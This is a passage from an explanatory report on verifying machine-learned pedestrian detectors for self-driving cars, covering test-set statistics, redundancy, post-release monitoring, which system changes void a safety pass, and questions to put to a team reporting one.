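A test with 1,000 scenes per group can show that error rates are below 1%, but safety targets for a whole vehicle are far stricter. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives one fatal event per 10 billion miles as a likely target for self-driving cars. A fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal event to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Tesla had collected just over nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. Those miles also would not directly support the claim, because human drivers could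 correct the system.

The National Academies also conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. They add that the validity of these components depends on the training data varying in every important way that later inputs will, which nobody can check before release.

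The opposing view is that a finite test can support a safety claim if other parts of the system also contribute to safety. Zhao and colleagues want to combine operational testing results with evidence from design and verification. Thomas and Conrad argue that a single learned component cannot be safe enough for most critical applications, but that engineers can add conventional checks, voting among different detectors, comparisons with maps, and monitoring. safe.trAIn, a rail project they describe, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. A few hundred independent scenes are enough to support a claim of that size. The figure is less lenient than it may sound, since another study they cite found that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

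Redundancy can help less than expected when detectors fail for the same reasons. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, that rises to about 11 in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same images could easily share a shortcut. To show directly that the pair misses fewer than one person in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 scenes without a joint miss. Most teams will instead have to argue that the two detectors fail for different reasons, for example because one uses radar.

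Limits on use have a similar weakness. The National Academies note that the component that checks whether a car is inside its operating domain may be learned, in which case it will also make errors. If a car is allowed to drive only in dry weather and its rain check fails on one wet trip in 20, it will sometimes drive in conditions that nobody tested. A physical limit, such as a fence around a factory site, is more dependable.

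Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) take a position between the two in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They identify extensions to conventional safety methods that, if combined in one framework, "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

The sceptics seem right that no practical verification set can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in 10 billion miles. But a set can put an upper bound on the error rate for named groups, and engineers can use that bound in a larger calculation. The calculation's weak point is any spurious correlation that all the data share.

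### What monitoring after release adds

Monitoring gives the team a chance to find such a coincidence after the system is in use. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears an ankle-length coat. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians will include about one such coat, too few to reveal a pattern. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 20 pedestrians a day will encounter about 20 such coats daily.

Misses are hard to notice because the detector gives the same output for a missed person as for an empty road. Abbaspour and colleagues list several warning signs that software can check without knowing the right answer, including unfamiliar inputs and changes in the system's confidence. These signs may not reveal a shortcut. The software may not flag a person in a long coat on an ordinary street as unfamiliar, and the detector may report high confidence that nobody is there. The National Academies explain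 that networks learn to represent only what their training task requires, so they may not detect that an object is new if it differs only in features the task doesn't require. A monitor can also rely on a shortcut, as SMIRK's filter apparently did when it rejected the road worker.

Signals from outside the detector are more useful. A radar echo or sudden braking by the driver may indicate a person the detector missed. Late detections help too. If the detector first reports someone at 10 metres, software can trace that person back through the earlier images and mark the ones in which the detector should have found them. People can then label these images and look for features that the missed people share, such as coats.

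Some of this can happen before anyone depends on the detector. Hawkins and colleagues describe shadow deployment, in which a new system runs in its real environment while an established one stays in control. The team can investigate cases where the two systems' outputs differ, but this won't reveal people whom both systems miss.

Paterson and colleagues use the term "online monitoring" for checks on the component while it runs. If the component stops meeting its requirements, the system should switch to an alternative or to a safer mode. They also recommend offline monitoring, in which people review whether the requirements are still suitable. In one case, an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its designers had not identified this hazard, which emerged in use and led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

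Monitoring detects a shortcut only after real people have encountered it, so it does not justify leaving out a group that the team could have tested. According to the National Academies, teams will also find little guidance on evaluating learned systems in operation, whether in academic papers, standards or engineering practice.

### Which changes void a pass

A pass applies to one trained model in one system and one operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment process for every update, and the National Academies warn that small changes can have very large effects on behaviour. But not every change requires a full set of new images. The table lists suggested minimum responses to some common changes.

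| Change | Why the pass may no longer hold | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The new model may rely on other features | Test every group on fresh images |
| Conversion to run on the car's chip | Less precise numbers can change the answers | Rerun the verification images on that chip |
| New camera or image processing | The inputs differ from those tested | Collect images with the new equipment for every group |
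| New country, season or type of road | New coincidental features may matter | Review the list and add groups |
| Removal of the radar | The detector's error limit relied on it | Recalculate the limit and compare it with the results |

Paterson and colleagues give an example of the second change. Developers train a model with one software library but need a lighter library for the vehicle, and the lighter one stores the model's parameters less precisely. Testing on the old images again is reasonable here as long as the developers have not seen them and do not adjust the model to the results.

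The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand for beds. If a hospital fills up and starts admitting only the sickest patients, earlier test results could become misleading.

Suppose a city removes half of its marked crossings, so more people cross elsewhere. If the pedestrian detector passed a test that set an error limit for each group, that result still holds, because the error rate within each group need not change. The expected number of accidents may change, so the team should recalculate it. If the city instead paints its crossings in bright colours, it creates a kind of scene that the test did not cover.

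### Questions for a team that reports a pass

1. Which coincidental features did you list, who suggested them, and which did you decide not to test?
2. How many independent scenes did each group contain, and how many misses and false alarms were there in each?
3. Can you show that you fixed the limits and the rules for disputed images before anyone ran the detector?
4. Did a deliberately faulty detector fail on the same images?
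5. Do any places, people or suppliers appear in both the development data and the verification set?
6. How many versions failed before this one passed, and what did you tell the developers each time?
7. Is the model in the product identical to the one you tested, and does it run on the same hardware?
8. What keeps the system within the conditions you tested, and how often does that safeguard fail?
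9. After release, how would you find out about a person whom the detector never reported?
10. Which changes would make you withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to do so?
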